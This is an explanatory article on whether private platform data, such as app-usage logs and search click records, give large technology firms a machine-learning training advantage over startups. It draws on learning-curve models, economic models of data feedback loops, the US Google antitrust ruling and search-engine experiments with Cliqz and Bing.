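# Private platform data and the training advantage it gives large technology firms over startups

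## What is private platform data, and when does it give a training advantage?

Private platform data are the records that large technology companies keep of what people do on their phones, computers, accounts, search pages and feeds. They are private in the sense that outsiders mostly cannot see them, and many are mundane. A platform is a company whose operating system, app store, account, search engine or feed many other businesses and users depend on, such as Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Platforms use these records partly to build machine learning models, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A startup, meaning a young company without such a position, also needs examples but must find them elsewhere. Sometimes this leaves it with a clearly worse model, but often it makes little difference.

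### From a log entry to a training example

Suppose a commuter opens a weather app on an Android phone at 8:02 a.m. and leaves it at 8:06. The phone's operating system records one event when a screen of the app comes to the foreground and another when it goes to the background. According to Google's Android Developers reference page *UsageEvents.Event*, each record contains the app's package name (a unique identifier), the type of event, and the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. The system calculates the four minutes of use by subtracting the first time from the second. According to Android Developers' *UsageStatsManager*, it keeps individual events for only a few days but also totals usage by day, week, month and year.

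Before the two events can be used to train a model, someone has to pick a task. An obvious task is to predict which app the commuter will open next. *LLMApp* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to do this so that the phone can load the app into memory early and it starts faster. A training example for this task consists of features, which are the model's inputs, and a label, which is the answer it should give. *STAP* (Fan and Liu, 2026) uses four features per event: the app, whether it opened or closed, the exact time, and the hour of the day. *MISApp* (2026) also uses the mobile base station that the phone was connected to, which gives a rough indication of location. The label is the next app the person opened. If the commuter opened a bus timetable at 8:07, the finished example has the features "weather app, closed, 8:06, hour 8" and the label "bus timetable". Nobody had to write that label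 by hand, because the log recorded it a minute later.

The hour of use is worth including. In records from Shanghai, Liu and colleagues found that weather app use peaks at around 8 a.m., while entertainment app use peaks at around 11 a.m. and 8 p.m.

Training is the process of fitting a model to many such examples. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and for each example it gives a probability for every app it could name. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. If the right answer is the bus timetable and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln(0.2), about 1.61. The training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the timetable later gets 0.5, the loss has fallen to 0.69. Fan and Liu's model is small, with about 5.5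 million parameters, and they ran it through its training logs 1,200 times.

A log can show which app a commuter opened next, but many training labels are less certain because they infer an opinion from behaviour. Four minutes in a weather app could mean an absorbing forecast or a radar map that wouldn't load. Behaviour that a model treats as a judgment of quality is called implicit feedback, and the standard example is the click. According to *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), people can label search results for relevance reliably, but this is expensive at scale, and clicks are easier to collect. However, users click more on results that are higher on the page, so a click reflects the position as well as the result. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, describes a similar problem with popularity, where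 a system keeps showing items that already have many clicks and neglects relevant ones that have few. A company can correct for some of this if it knows what it showed and where, which is one reason a list of clicks without the pages they came from would be much less valuable to an outsider.

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained in two stages, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, its ruling on how to remedy Google's search monopoly. In pre-training, developers give the model enormous amounts of text, mostly from public web pages, and train it to predict each next word or piece of a word. As in the phone example, but with words in place of apps, the sequence so far supplies the features and the next item is the label. In post-training, developers adjust that base model with chosen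 data to make it good at particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. Private records could in principle be used at either stage. The stage matters because a record that adds nothing to a trillion words of web text in pre-training may still be useful in post-training as a good example of what a user wanted.

### Provided, observed and inferred data

The commuter's phone recorded the 8:02 entry automatically. *The Use of Data by Online Services* (Abecassis and Morgan, 2019), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, classifies data by how a company obtains them. Provided data are what users knowingly enter, such as a name, a message, a photo or a "like". Observed data are what a system records about people's behaviour while they use it, such as the 8:02 entry or the moment when a viewer pauses a video. Inferred data are what a company computes from either kind,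 for instance that the commuter probably takes the bus to work. The study puts simple sums such as view counts in a separate class, "derived" data, and reserves "inferred" for probabilistic guesses, but this distinction matters little for training.

In interviews, 19 online services typically put the most value on observed data. That seems right for training too, because any startup can ask its users for their age, but very few companies can log every app a person opens.

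Companies also buy records from data brokers, mostly to aim advertising. The records that platforms collect themselves fall into roughly six kinds:

| Kind | What an entry may hold | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The query, the results on the page, clicks, quick returns to the page | The search engine |
| App usage | Which app came to the foreground, when, and for how long | The phone's operating system; each app maker sees only its own app |
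| Device telemetry | Crashes, errors, device model, software version, performance | The maker of the device or operating system, and each program's maker for that program |
| Sign-in | Which account entered which site or app, and when | The identity provider, such as Google or Facebook, and the site itself |
| Feed and advertising | Posts and ads on screen, watching time, clicks, visits to other companies' sites | The company that runs the feed or the advertising network |
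| Content and chats | Messages, photos, documents, conversations with a chatbot | The service that carries or stores them, unless encryption hides the content from it |

### Three uses of the same record

A platform that holds the 8:02 entry can do quite different things with it, and arguments about "data advantages" often run them together.

The company can use the commuter's log entry in three ways. It can train a shared model on the entry and those of millions of other people. Each entry shifts the parameters a little, and the model then serves everyone, including people whose logs were not used in training. The company can also personalise the phone. A model running on it takes the commuter's own recent log as input and moves the bus timetable to the front of the screen, without changing its parameters. Finally, the company can use the entry as business intelligence, which needs no machine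 learning. An analyst might add up the app openings, notice that a small bus app has tripled its audience since spring, and suggest buying or copying it.

Only the shared model can give a training advantage, meaning a lead in model quality that comes from having records others lack. Suppose a phone maker and a startup each offer a next-app predictor, and the commuter tries both. On Android, the startup's app can read the log of other apps only if the user grants it permission in the phone's settings, so the phone maker starts with an advantage in access. Once the commuter grants permission, both models have the same personal history. If the phone maker's guesses are still better, the lead comes from training or from better engineers, and separating the two is a persistent difficulty in measuring training advantages. The rise of the bus app doesn't affect either model's guesses. The phone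 maker's advantages in access and intelligence may well hurt the startup more than any training advantage, but a larger training set would not remove them.

Fan and Liu's experiment shows how far training and personalisation can be separated. They replaced every app's name with a random number and reshuffled the numbers for each person and each pass through the data, so the model's parameters could not store associations such as weather apps being used in the morning. The model could still learn how habits work in general, but it had to infer a particular person's habits from that person's log at the time of prediction, using up to 4,096 events, or about 2,000 app openings. Accuracy rose steadily as they lengthened this history and levelled off at around 4,096 events. Much of the prediction quality therefore came from the user's own log, which the user can share with anyone.

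### Four tests for a training advantage

In *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) argued that big data by itself seldom meets the four conditions that management theory sets for a lasting advantage, which are that a resource be inimitable, rare, valuable and non-substitutable. People leave similar traces with many companies, and brokers sell much of the rest. One broker, Acxiom, advertised information on about 700 million consumers. WhatsApp became a serious rival to companies that already had huge messaging databases. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, funded the work. Many of its examples come from marketing, where a rough customer profile is enough for tasks such as finding expectant parents, so they may not apply to tasks such as ranking results for very rare searches.

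Their conditions still make a good starting point. For training they need two changes, one to deal with quantity and one to deal with the law. They also have to apply to a record and a task together, never to "data" in general; the OECD, in *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*, makes the same point when it describes data as heterogeneous goods whose value depends on the context of use. A record gives a platform a training advantage on a task if:

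1. The record is informative about the task. A model that has it does better than one that lacks it, by enough to justify the cost of using it.
2. Others cannot get the record or a good replacement for it, whether by buying, by asking volunteers, or from public sources.
3. The smaller amount that a startup can gather is too little.
4. The platform may lawfully use the record for this purpose. Privacy law, the terms users agreed to or a court order can leave a company with records that it may store but not train on.

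Having more data gives a platform a training advantage only if the extra data improves its model enough to matter, and this is the condition people most often overlook. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, write a model's performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d. They assume that performance always rises with more data but that, past some point, each further batch adds less. If a platform has D examples and a startup has d, the platform's advantage is f(D) − f(d), which can be tiny even when D is a thousand times d. How fast the curve flattens depends on the task. Lambrecht and Tucker note that Google reported typically running its analyses on random samples of 0.1 percent of the available data, although estimating an average is easier than covering rare cases. A small gap in performance can still matter a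 great deal if a product is worthless below some level of quality. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe give the example of self-driving cars, where a company takes the whole market if it has the most data and is the only one to reach that level.

Search clicks give Google a training advantage in ranking search results. The court found that user data improve Google's results at every stage of the search process. Rivals could not get these data because Google had paid for more than a decade to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, and most queries went to the default. Google trains one of its ranking systems on 13 months of user data, an amount that the court said would take Bing, Microsoft's search engine, over 17 years to collect. That difference in volume does not by itself prove better results. But the judge accepted testimony from the founder of DuckDuckGo, a small search engine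 with an interest in the outcome, that access to Google's records would improve its results, especially for the many rare searches that together make up much of the demand. The ruling left Google free to keep training its ranking on these records but ordered it to share some of them with qualified competitors. The European Union imposed its own sharing duty in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026).

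Present evidence doesn't show that the 8:02 entry gives a training advantage in predicting the next app. The entry is informative, but a startup can collect such logs from volunteers who grant permission, and it seems not to need many. Fan and Liu trained their model on 677 people in Shanghai and then tested it, with no further training, on 292 people in North America who used different apps. Its first guess was right 69 percent of the time, against 29 percent for always guessing the person's most-used app. The best published model trained on the North American logs themselves, which cover fewer than 300 people, reached 76 percent. Both datasets date from 2016 to 2018 and are far too small to show what a hundred million logs would add, so a phone maker might still do better than 76 percent by a margin that outsiders can't measure.

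Whether a record gives an advantage can also depend on the task. Google considered pre-training its Gemini language models on the same click-and-query records that help it so much in ranking search results, but decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. This account comes from a Google executive's testimony, and Google had reason to play down the records' value in court, but witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies do not use such records for pre-training either. The court also found that Google's Gemini app had no distinct advantage over rival chatbots in factual accuracy, and it declined to make Google share the data behind its Gemini models.

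## How much does more data improve a model?

How much a platform gains from having a hundred times a startup's records depends on the learning curve, which shows how model quality changes with the amount of training data. Researchers have mostly fitted one of two shapes to this curve, and the difference between them matters a lot for a startup that hopes to catch up by growing.

### Two learning curves

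On a logarithmic curve, accuracy follows the formula

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(d)

where d is the number of training examples and a and b are constants for the task. Each tenfold increase in data adds b points, whether it takes a company from 1,000 examples to 10,000 or from 100 million to a billion.

On a power law with a floor, the formula gives the error instead:

error = e + c × d^(−β)

The floor, e, is the error that remains no matter how much data a company collects. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a fair coin, which any model will predict wrongly half the time. The constant c sets how much error data can remove, and β sets how quickly more data removes it. With β = 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the removable error.

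In this invented example, a startup has 10,000 records and a platform has 1 million. The logarithmic curve uses a = 40 and b = 5, and the power law uses a floor of 20 percent, c = 2,000 and β = 0.5. Both formulas put the startup at 60 percent accuracy. The table shows what happens as both companies grow at the same rate, so that the platform always has 100 times as much data.

| Startup's records | Platform's records | Logarithmic curve: startup, platform, gap | Power law with floor: startup, platform, gap |
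|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 60, 70, 10 points | 60, 78, 18 points |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 65, 75, 10 points | 73.7, 79.4, 5.7 points |
| 1 million | 100 million | 70, 80, 10 points | 78, 79.8, 1.8 points |

If a large firm has 100 times as much data as a startup, the gap on the logarithmic curve is b × log₁₀(100), or 2b, regardless of how much data the startup has. On the power law, the gap is 0.9 × c/√d, where d is the startup's data. This gap starts out larger, at 18 points, but shrinks as the startup gets more data. A startup on the steep part of a curve can therefore be far behind even if the curve later levels off.

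The logarithm can't hold forever, since with these numbers it would exceed 100 percent beyond a trillion records. Over a limited range, a logarithm and a power law can be hard to tell apart. Most of the experiments that Tucker and colleagues reviewed fitted power laws, though one group preferred a logarithm. The gains generally depended on making the model larger along with the data, and the model improved only marginally in an experiment that kept its size fixed. Some of the advantage that seems to come from having more data may therefore come from having more computing power.

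A gain in percentage points of accuracy is also a poor guide to what users would pay for it. If a system does a task correctly with probability p, it completes p/(1−p) tasks on average before its first mistake. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy adds less than one point but raises that average from 99 tasks to 999. In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright apply this to Mobileye, which makes collision-warning systems for cars. A moderate amount of driving data might get such a system to 90 percent accuracy. Reaching 99.99 percent would take vastly more data, but most of the system's value comes from that improvement.

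### Why the total number of records misleads

Both formulas represent the amount of data as a single number, d. But a model learns different things from a million records depending on whether they come from a million people who each used a service once or a thousand people who each used it a thousand times.

More records per person mostly improve a model for that person, which Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. Their example, a smart thermostat, learns a household's preferred temperatures quickly and then has little left to learn, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to make one, now has serious competitors. Fan and Liu's app predictor likewise stopped improving after about 2,000 of a person's app openings. Records from more people help a model learn what people have in common, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. For example, every driver who uses Google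 Maps improves the traffic forecast for the others.

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) used Amazon's own retail sales data to measure how forecasts improve as a shop sells more products (N is their number) and as each product's sales history gets longer (T is its length, for example in weeks). Statistical theory suggested that the relative error should fall in line with 1/√N + 1/√T. For a hypothetical shop with 10,000 products and 100 weeks of sales, the sum is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. A hundred times as many products would lower it only to 0.101, while four times as many weeks would lower it to 0.06.

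Amazon's forecasts improved as products built up a longer sales history, but adding more products made essentially no difference. If that holds for other retailers, one that has sold the same few hundred items for years might forecast their sales about as well as Amazon does. A startup has no such history and can't build it any faster by signing up more customers. The result covers one company and one task, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Amazon's data are private. A product's past sales are also unusually informative about its future sales, so a wider range of data may well matter more in search or recommendation.

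Breadth matters most for rare cases. Suppose the startup in the invented example runs a search engine with 10,000 recorded searches, and the platform runs one with 1 million. A query that makes up one search in 100 appears about 100 times in the startup's log and 10,000 times in the platform's, and 100 examples may be plenty. A query that makes up one search in 100,000 appears about ten times in the platform's log and most likely never in the startup's. Such rare queries, known as the long tail, can together make up much of the demand.

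The long tail also helps explain why some learning curves keep rising. Suppose that queries with a frequency between one in 100 and one in 1,000 make up a tenth of all searches, those between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 another tenth, and so on. Each tenfold increase in data then lets the model learn one more band of queries and raises performance by about the same amount, producing a logarithmic curve. This happens even if the model learns each query quickly and then stops improving on it. The curve flattens early when nearly all the demand is for common cases. Hagiu and Wright point out that rare cases matter little when a service recommends films but may be critical for a self-driving car in a dust storm.

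Cold start is the problem of making predictions about a user or item with no history. A music app has no data on the taste of someone who signed up a minute ago, so it has to offer what most people like. A product that went on sale this morning has almost no sales history, so its forecast is less accurate, however many other products the shop sells. A platform can sometimes fill the gap with data from its other services, since the new listener may have used its search engine for ten years. A startup has this problem with every user and every item at once.

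Large platforms can also lack relevant data when a task is new. The startup x.ai built a software agent that arranged meetings by email. In 2015 its founder, Dennis Mortensen, was asked whether Google's huge store of mail and calendar records threatened the company. He answered that Google had no relevant data at all, because its records contained no negotiations between an agent and a person. He had an interest in saying so, but he seems to have been right about that task at that time.

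### The feedback loop

A training advantage would be much more serious if it fed on itself. More users would bring more data, more data a better product, and a better product more users. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Users leave records as a by-product of using a service, and only the company that serves them gets the records.
2. The records make the product better, or make it cheaper to improve.
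3. Users move to the better product.
4. There is always more to gain from further records, so the leader's advantage never runs out.

If all four hold, the market should tip, meaning that one company ends up with practically all the users.

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, turned this into a model of two companies that take turns investing in quality. Raising quality by an amount x costs a company

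γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its share of users in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovation and α is the importance of user data. Let α be 0.4. A company with 80 percent of the users then pays 0.08 per unit of improvement in the part of the cost that depends on data, and a rival with 20 percent pays 0.32. The leader therefore improves more, wins more users, and finds the next improvement cheaper still.

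Prüfer and Schottmüller proved that, given enough time, the market tips from almost any starting gap in quality. Both companies then nearly stop innovating, because the loser knows that the leader could match any improvement at a lower cost, and the leader knows that the loser is aware of this. A newcomer without data pays the full α on its first investment, and if it is otherwise no more efficient than the incumbent, it has to win over half the market immediately. Much better technology can make up for the missing data.

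The theorem assumes that α is positive, so it doesn't show whether user data matter that much in a particular market. It also assumes that quality has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the leader would eventually run out of useful improvements, and a smaller company that kept some of its users would catch up. The power law with a floor has such a limit. So premise 4 is a crux, and whether it holds depends on the shape of the learning curve. For search, Prüfer and Schottmüller cite evidence that more data still help at the scale of the web.

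The loop can continue even when data go stale quickly, because the leader still collects more fresh records every day as its old ones become worthless. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, only the latest period's users count, and the market still tips toward one firm. Hagiu and Wright, however, argue that a leader can't turn its records into a lasting lead when data go stale quickly.

Premise 1 fails if rivals can get similar records elsewhere. The dozens of spam-filter companies, for example, can buy user data fairly cheaply. The step from records to a lasting lead fails if rivals can see the resulting improvement and copy it, as they often can with an app's design. If a product learns about each user only from that user's own data, the data help the firm keep existing customers but not attract new ones. Premise 3 can fail in the leader's favour. Part of Google's clicks came from its default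 contracts and would have continued for a while even if a rival's results had been better.

Prices can also break the loop in which more data brings in more customers, who supply more data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two companies that can both sell below cost to attract customers. Each product gives customers a basic value plus an amount that rises with the company's past sales, up to a maximum. Which company wins depends on the discounted value of everything each would learn if it won from now on, and the data it holds today is only part of that.

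An entrant with no data can win, as a hypothetical example shows. The two products are equal apart from what each firm learns from data. The incumbent has nothing left to learn, and its learning is worth 10 to each customer in every period. The entrant has a better algorithm, and its learning will be worth 0 in the first period, 6 in the second and 12 from then on. If both sides value a gain one period away at 90 percent of the same gain now, the entrant's discounted average is 0.09 × 6 + 0.81 × 12, or about 10.3. Because this is more than 10, the entrant can afford to subsidise its early customers until its product is better. At 80 percent, the entrant's average is about 8.6 and the incumbent keeps the market.

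The entrant in this example must be able to cut its price. Hagiu and Wright note that if both products must be free, and each firm uses what it learns from some customers to improve its product for all of them, customers choose whichever product is better today. The incumbent then wins by 10 to 0 in the first period, and the entrant never gets the customers it needs to learn from. Search engines and social feeds are free, so a startup in those markets would have to pay people to use its product or offer something else they want. This probably makes the loop hardest to break there.

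Both models also apply to proposals to make market leaders share their data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing gives both companies the same costs and removes the force that tips the market, although overall welfare can rise or fall. In Hagiu and Wright's, a strong entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data soon has less reason to subsidise customers now, and customers sometimes lose more from this than they later gain.

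### A head start in simulation

*The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) simulates companies learning from their users, which neither of the previous models does. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) combines the simulations with theoretical results. In the simulations, two companies have the same ten options, such as ten ways to arrange a page. Each option satisfies a user with a fixed probability that neither company knows. Two thousand users arrive one at a time, and each goes to the company with the higher reputation, which is the average satisfaction of its last 100 users. Each company learns only from its own users.

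This is a competitive version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem where a learner must choose between using the option that looks best and trying others to learn more. A "greedy" company always uses the option that looks best. A company using Thompson sampling, a more advanced method, tries each option roughly in proportion to how likely it thinks that option is to be the best. Without competitors, the company using Thompson sampling ends up with better results.

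In one set of simulations, the incumbent had 200 users to itself before the entrant arrived, and the options varied widely in quality. When the incumbent used Thompson sampling, the entrant won an average of at most 12 percent of later users, whichever method it chose. When the entrant also used Thompson sampling, it averaged 0.3 percent.

A head start gives an incumbent both data and an established reputation, so Aridor and colleagues ran further simulations to separate the two. Either one alone gave the incumbent a significant advantage. The data lead helped more than the reputation lead when the incumbent used a more advanced learning method. Even a small data lead could grow into a large difference in market share. This challenges Bajari and colleagues and Lambrecht and Tucker, who reasoned from diminishing returns to data. A few extra records may hardly improve a model considered in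 isolation, but when firms compete, a slightly better model attracts more users, and their records also go to the leader.

In the simulations, the better algorithm did not always win. When both companies entered together with 20 initial users each, the one using Thompson sampling averaged 31 percent of the market against a rival using a greedy algorithm, because its experiments made its early service worse. With 250 initial users each, it won 72 percent. A startup with the better method may still need a few hundred users who will tolerate its experiments.

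It is unclear how far this applies outside the simulation. All the simulated users notice and act on even the slightest difference in reputation, so small leads must grow faster than they would among people who stick with a habit or never compare. When Aridor and colleagues let a small share of users choose at random, the better learning method won if that share was large enough.

### Does better data efficiency help startups?

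Data efficiency is the quality that a system reaches with a given amount of data, and researchers keep improving it. Tucker and colleagues concluded that these improvements only partly favor startups, which are short of data. Better efficiency lets more companies reach any given level of quality, but it also gives every company, including the platform, a better model from the data it already has.

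A technique that makes better use of data may help a large platform more than a startup, for several reasons. A model that raises engagement by 5 percent earns more for a company with a billion users than for one with a thousand. If customers all choose the best product, an improvement that every company adopts leaves the ranking unchanged. And some products, such as self-driving cars, need a level of quality that only the platform may reach. Suppose that accuracy rises 5 points with each tenfold increase in data, and that customers will only accept 72 percent. The startup is at 60 and the platform at 70, so neither can sell. If a new technique then makes every record worth ten, the startup moves to 65 and the platform to 75, and only the platform can sell.

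This monopoly may be temporary, though. Two more such improvements would bring the startup to 75 as well. Where quality has a ceiling, as it does under the power law, the platform reaches it first while the startup keeps improving. The argument from engagement is about company size, not a training advantage, because the larger company would earn more from the improvement even if both had identical data.

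The gap also depends heavily on how a technique improves data efficiency. Tucker and colleagues describe some techniques as multiplying a company's data and others as adding to them. Multiplying both companies' records by ten leaves the gap on the logarithmic curve at 10 points, but adding the same number of examples to each narrows it. Transfer learning, in which developers train a model on one dataset and then adapt it to another task, can work roughly like adding examples. If both companies receive the equivalent of a million, the startup has 1.01 million and the platform 2 million, and the gap falls from 10 points to about 1.5.

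Hagiu and Wright's model suggests that a startup's position on the curve matters too. They consider an S-shaped curve, on which data have no value below a minimum amount, then become increasingly useful until a maximum, after which more data add nothing. If neither company has reached the minimum, bringing both equally closer to it favours the one with more data, which starts to benefit sooner. Once both have passed it, bringing them equally closer to the maximum favours the one behind, because the leader has less time to benefit from its lead. So a startup with a working product should gain ground from such improvements, while one that doesn't yet have a working product may fall further behind.

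## What do search records teach a model?

Search offers the best measurements of what private data are worth. In the US antitrust case against Google, its engineers had to explain under oath how their ranking systems use click-and-query data, the records of what people searched for, what the engine showed them and what they clicked. Two teams of economists also obtained internal data from search engines. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) studied a tiny German engine and found that more data clearly improved its results for rare queries. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used Bing's logs and estimated that even Google's data would improve Bing only slightly. These findings conflict less than they seem to, although the teams disagree on some points.

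### How Google uses its logs

A search engine collects web pages into an index, picks out those that might answer a query, and ranks them by a score. The score combines signals, which are numbers describing a page or its fit with the query. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google's simplest signals are counts, such as how many people clicked a page after a certain query. The most complex come from deep-learning models, which learn patterns from very large datasets.

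Glue is Google's "super query log". For each search, it records the query's text and language, how Google interpreted the query (for instance, by correcting its spelling), and the user's location and type of device. It also records the ten ordinary links on the page, any extras such as maps or images, and what the user did on the page, including clicks, hovering over a link and the time spent there.

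Navboost is the part of Glue that covers ordinary web results. A witness at the trial called it a "memorization system" and "just a giant table". For example, if 1,000 people search for "night bus 14", and 620 click on the operator's timetable and 90 on a newspaper article about the route, the table stores both counts beside the query. Google can then rank the timetable higher the next time someone enters the query, without needing a model of what a bus is.

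A table of click counts doesn't help with a query that nobody has entered before, so its value depends on how many different queries it covers. Google's Navboost uses 13 months of worldwide searches, which Bing would need over 17 years to collect. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) also cited an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases entered on Google or Bing within a week. Of these, 93 percent were entered only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing, so both engines could have counted clicks for about one phrase in 45 that week.

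RankEmbed gives better results than earlier ranking models, which used 100 times as much data. It is an embedding model, which turns a query and a web page into lists of numbers that are similar when the two are about similar things. It can therefore find a page about late-night buses even if the page lacks some of the words in the query. Google trains RankEmbed on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores that human raters gave to search results. The published ruling redacts the size of that part, but Google's vice president of search, Pandu Nayak, testified that it was a "small fraction" of the company's traffic. He said RankEmbed's later version helped particularly with the long tail, where understanding language matters more.

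RankEmbed replaced most of the data with a better model, so it probably lowers the amount of data that an outsider needs, but the ruling doesn't show whether a startup could collect enough. Even a small fraction of Google's traffic is a lot. Google handles billions of searches a day, so 70 days come to at least 140 billion, and if the blacked-out share were only 1 percent, it would amount to more than a billion searches. Google also has to retrain the model regularly to keep it up to date.

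Logs also help Google build its index. A page's popularity helps determine how often Google revisits it, and past queries help Google include the pages that people are likely to need. Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things and 500 billion connections among them, relies little on clicks. It comes from data feeds, web pages and the work of thousands of employees and contractors. A Google executive testified that click-and-query data play no "particularly meaningful" role in it, and the court accepted this when it refused to make Google share the database.

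### A small engine with less data

This testimony establishes that Google uses its logs, but not how much worse its results would be without them. Klein and colleagues tested this on Cliqz, a search engine from Munich that promised its users privacy and had its own index. They describe the results r that an engine returns as

r = f(q, I, D; θ)

where q is the query, I is the index, D is the data on past searches and θ stands for the parameters of the algorithm. Google and Cliqz differ in I, D and θ all at once, so a comparison of their results can't show which one matters. In the experiment, Cliqz changed only D.

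D consisted of counts much like Navboost's. Cliqz produced results at 12 levels of data, from 100 percent down to 0.1 percent, by multiplying every count by the level and rounding down. If ten people had clicked a page after a particular query, the count became 5 at the 50 percent level, 1 at 10 percent and 0 at 1 percent, which left the engine with no record that anyone had chosen that page for that query.

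Cliqz also pooled clicks from similar queries, so that a search for "Lady Gaga best hits" drew on clicks after "Lady Gaga hits". The supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* illustrates this with four pages that users clicked after three related queries. Page 1 has five clicks, page 2 has six, and pages 3 and 4 have two each, with each of those two clicks coming from a different query. Halving the clicks for each query and rounding down leaves pages 1 and 2 with two clicks each and the others with none. The engine then ranks page 1 first instead of page 2, and drops pages 3 and 4.

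The researchers drew 5,000 queries from one week in April 2020 and sorted them into five groups by popularity. Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated results for 493 of these queries without knowing which engine had produced them. They saw Cliqz's top five results at five of the 12 levels, as well as Google's and Bing's top five. Each page of results got about four ratings from 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 7 (completely satisfied). An empty page automatically got a 1.

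The table shows each engine's average rating with its full data, and how much Cliqz's rating changed when it had only half or a tenth of its data. The changes come from a regression that allows for differences between raters and between queries.

| Queries | Share of searches | Cliqz | Bing | Google | Cliqz with half its data | Cliqz with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
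| Next 0.8% | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 | −0.03 | −0.27 |
| Next 4% | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 | −0.05 | −0.66 |
| Next 20% (rare) | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 | −0.13 | −0.73 |
| Last 75% (rarest) | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 | −0.31 | −0.93 |

For popular queries, Cliqz did nearly as well as Google and reached roughly its best quality with about a fifth of its data. For the rarest queries, it was rated a point lower than Google, and its ratings were still rising when it used all its data. The two rarest groups of queries made up 74 percent of all searches. If every doubling of data had added another 0.3 points, Cliqz would have needed about ten times its data to match Google on the rarest queries. The experiment can't show whether the gains would have continued at that rate, and Klein and colleagues leave open whether Cliqz could ever have caught up.

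Part of the gap came from empty results pages. Cliqz returned nothing for half of the 493 queries with 1 percent of its data, and for 3 percent of them with all of it. Among the 243 queries for which it found something at every data level, it trailed Google on the rarest ones by only about half a point. The supplement suggests that these queries were easier.

The researchers call their estimates conservative for two reasons. An engine with less data would also have trained a worse algorithm, but Cliqz kept its algorithm unchanged. Real small samples are also noisier than scaled-down counts. Both points are fair, but the rounding rule could make the estimates too high. An engine with half the users would still have about half of the query-and-page pairs that a single user had clicked, whereas rounding down removes all of them, even when the counts are scaled to 90 percent. The experiment might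 therefore overstate how much halving the data worsens results on rare queries.

The fixed algorithm also limits what the experiment can show about training. It measures how much counts help as an input to a finished algorithm, which is closer to Navboost than to RankEmbed. Nobody has published a comparable test in which a search engine trains a model like RankEmbed on different amounts of click data and blind raters judge the results.

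Google's rankings may also have contributed to Cliqz's good results on popular queries. Cliqz collected data through its own browser and a Firefox extension, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, installed with 1 percent of German downloads from October 2017. The software recorded searches on any engine and the results that users chose, so some of the clicks in Cliqz's logs must have been on results that Google had already ranked.

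### Bing's learning curve

Allcott and colleagues studied Bing, a much larger engine, using logs that Microsoft gave them. They randomly sampled 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of between January 2021 and January 2022, then followed every search for those terms over the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

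Comparing common queries with rare ones would mislead, because common queries such as "facebook.com" are also easy to answer. Following each query from its first search avoids this problem, but the kind of people searching may change over time. People who search for a news event early may be keener to read about it than people who look it up a week later to check a date, and the click-through rate did fall gradually as queries aged. So the researchers predicted the click-through rate from the identity of the top result alone, and measured how this prediction changed as searches for a query accumulated. The method assumes that extra data affect clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order.

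They then fitted the curve

click-through rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where n is the number of earlier searches for the query. With θ = 0 the curve is a straight line. As θ approaches 1 it becomes a logarithm, and above 1 it flattens faster than a logarithm. The estimate was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03. This is very nearly the logarithmic curve, and for Bing each doubling of data added roughly half a percentage point.

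From this curve, the researchers calculated that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if it had Google's data. To estimate how many users this would bring, they used a separate field experiment with 2,354 American internet users, in which they had reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. These participants thought noticeably less of Bing, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Combining the two estimates, the researchers predicted that giving Bing Google's click data would leave Google's share of US desktop search unchanged to one decimal place, at 88.9 percent.

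Allcott and colleagues describe this part as more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions. They estimated the curve only from new queries, few of which become very popular, so its upper end is an extrapolation. The main version also ignores what Bing learns about one query from searches for another, although a version that allows for this gave similar results. The estimated effect of quality on market share is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a loss of up to 9 points for the reversed results. Even when they assumed the strongest response that their data allowed, sharing had little effect.

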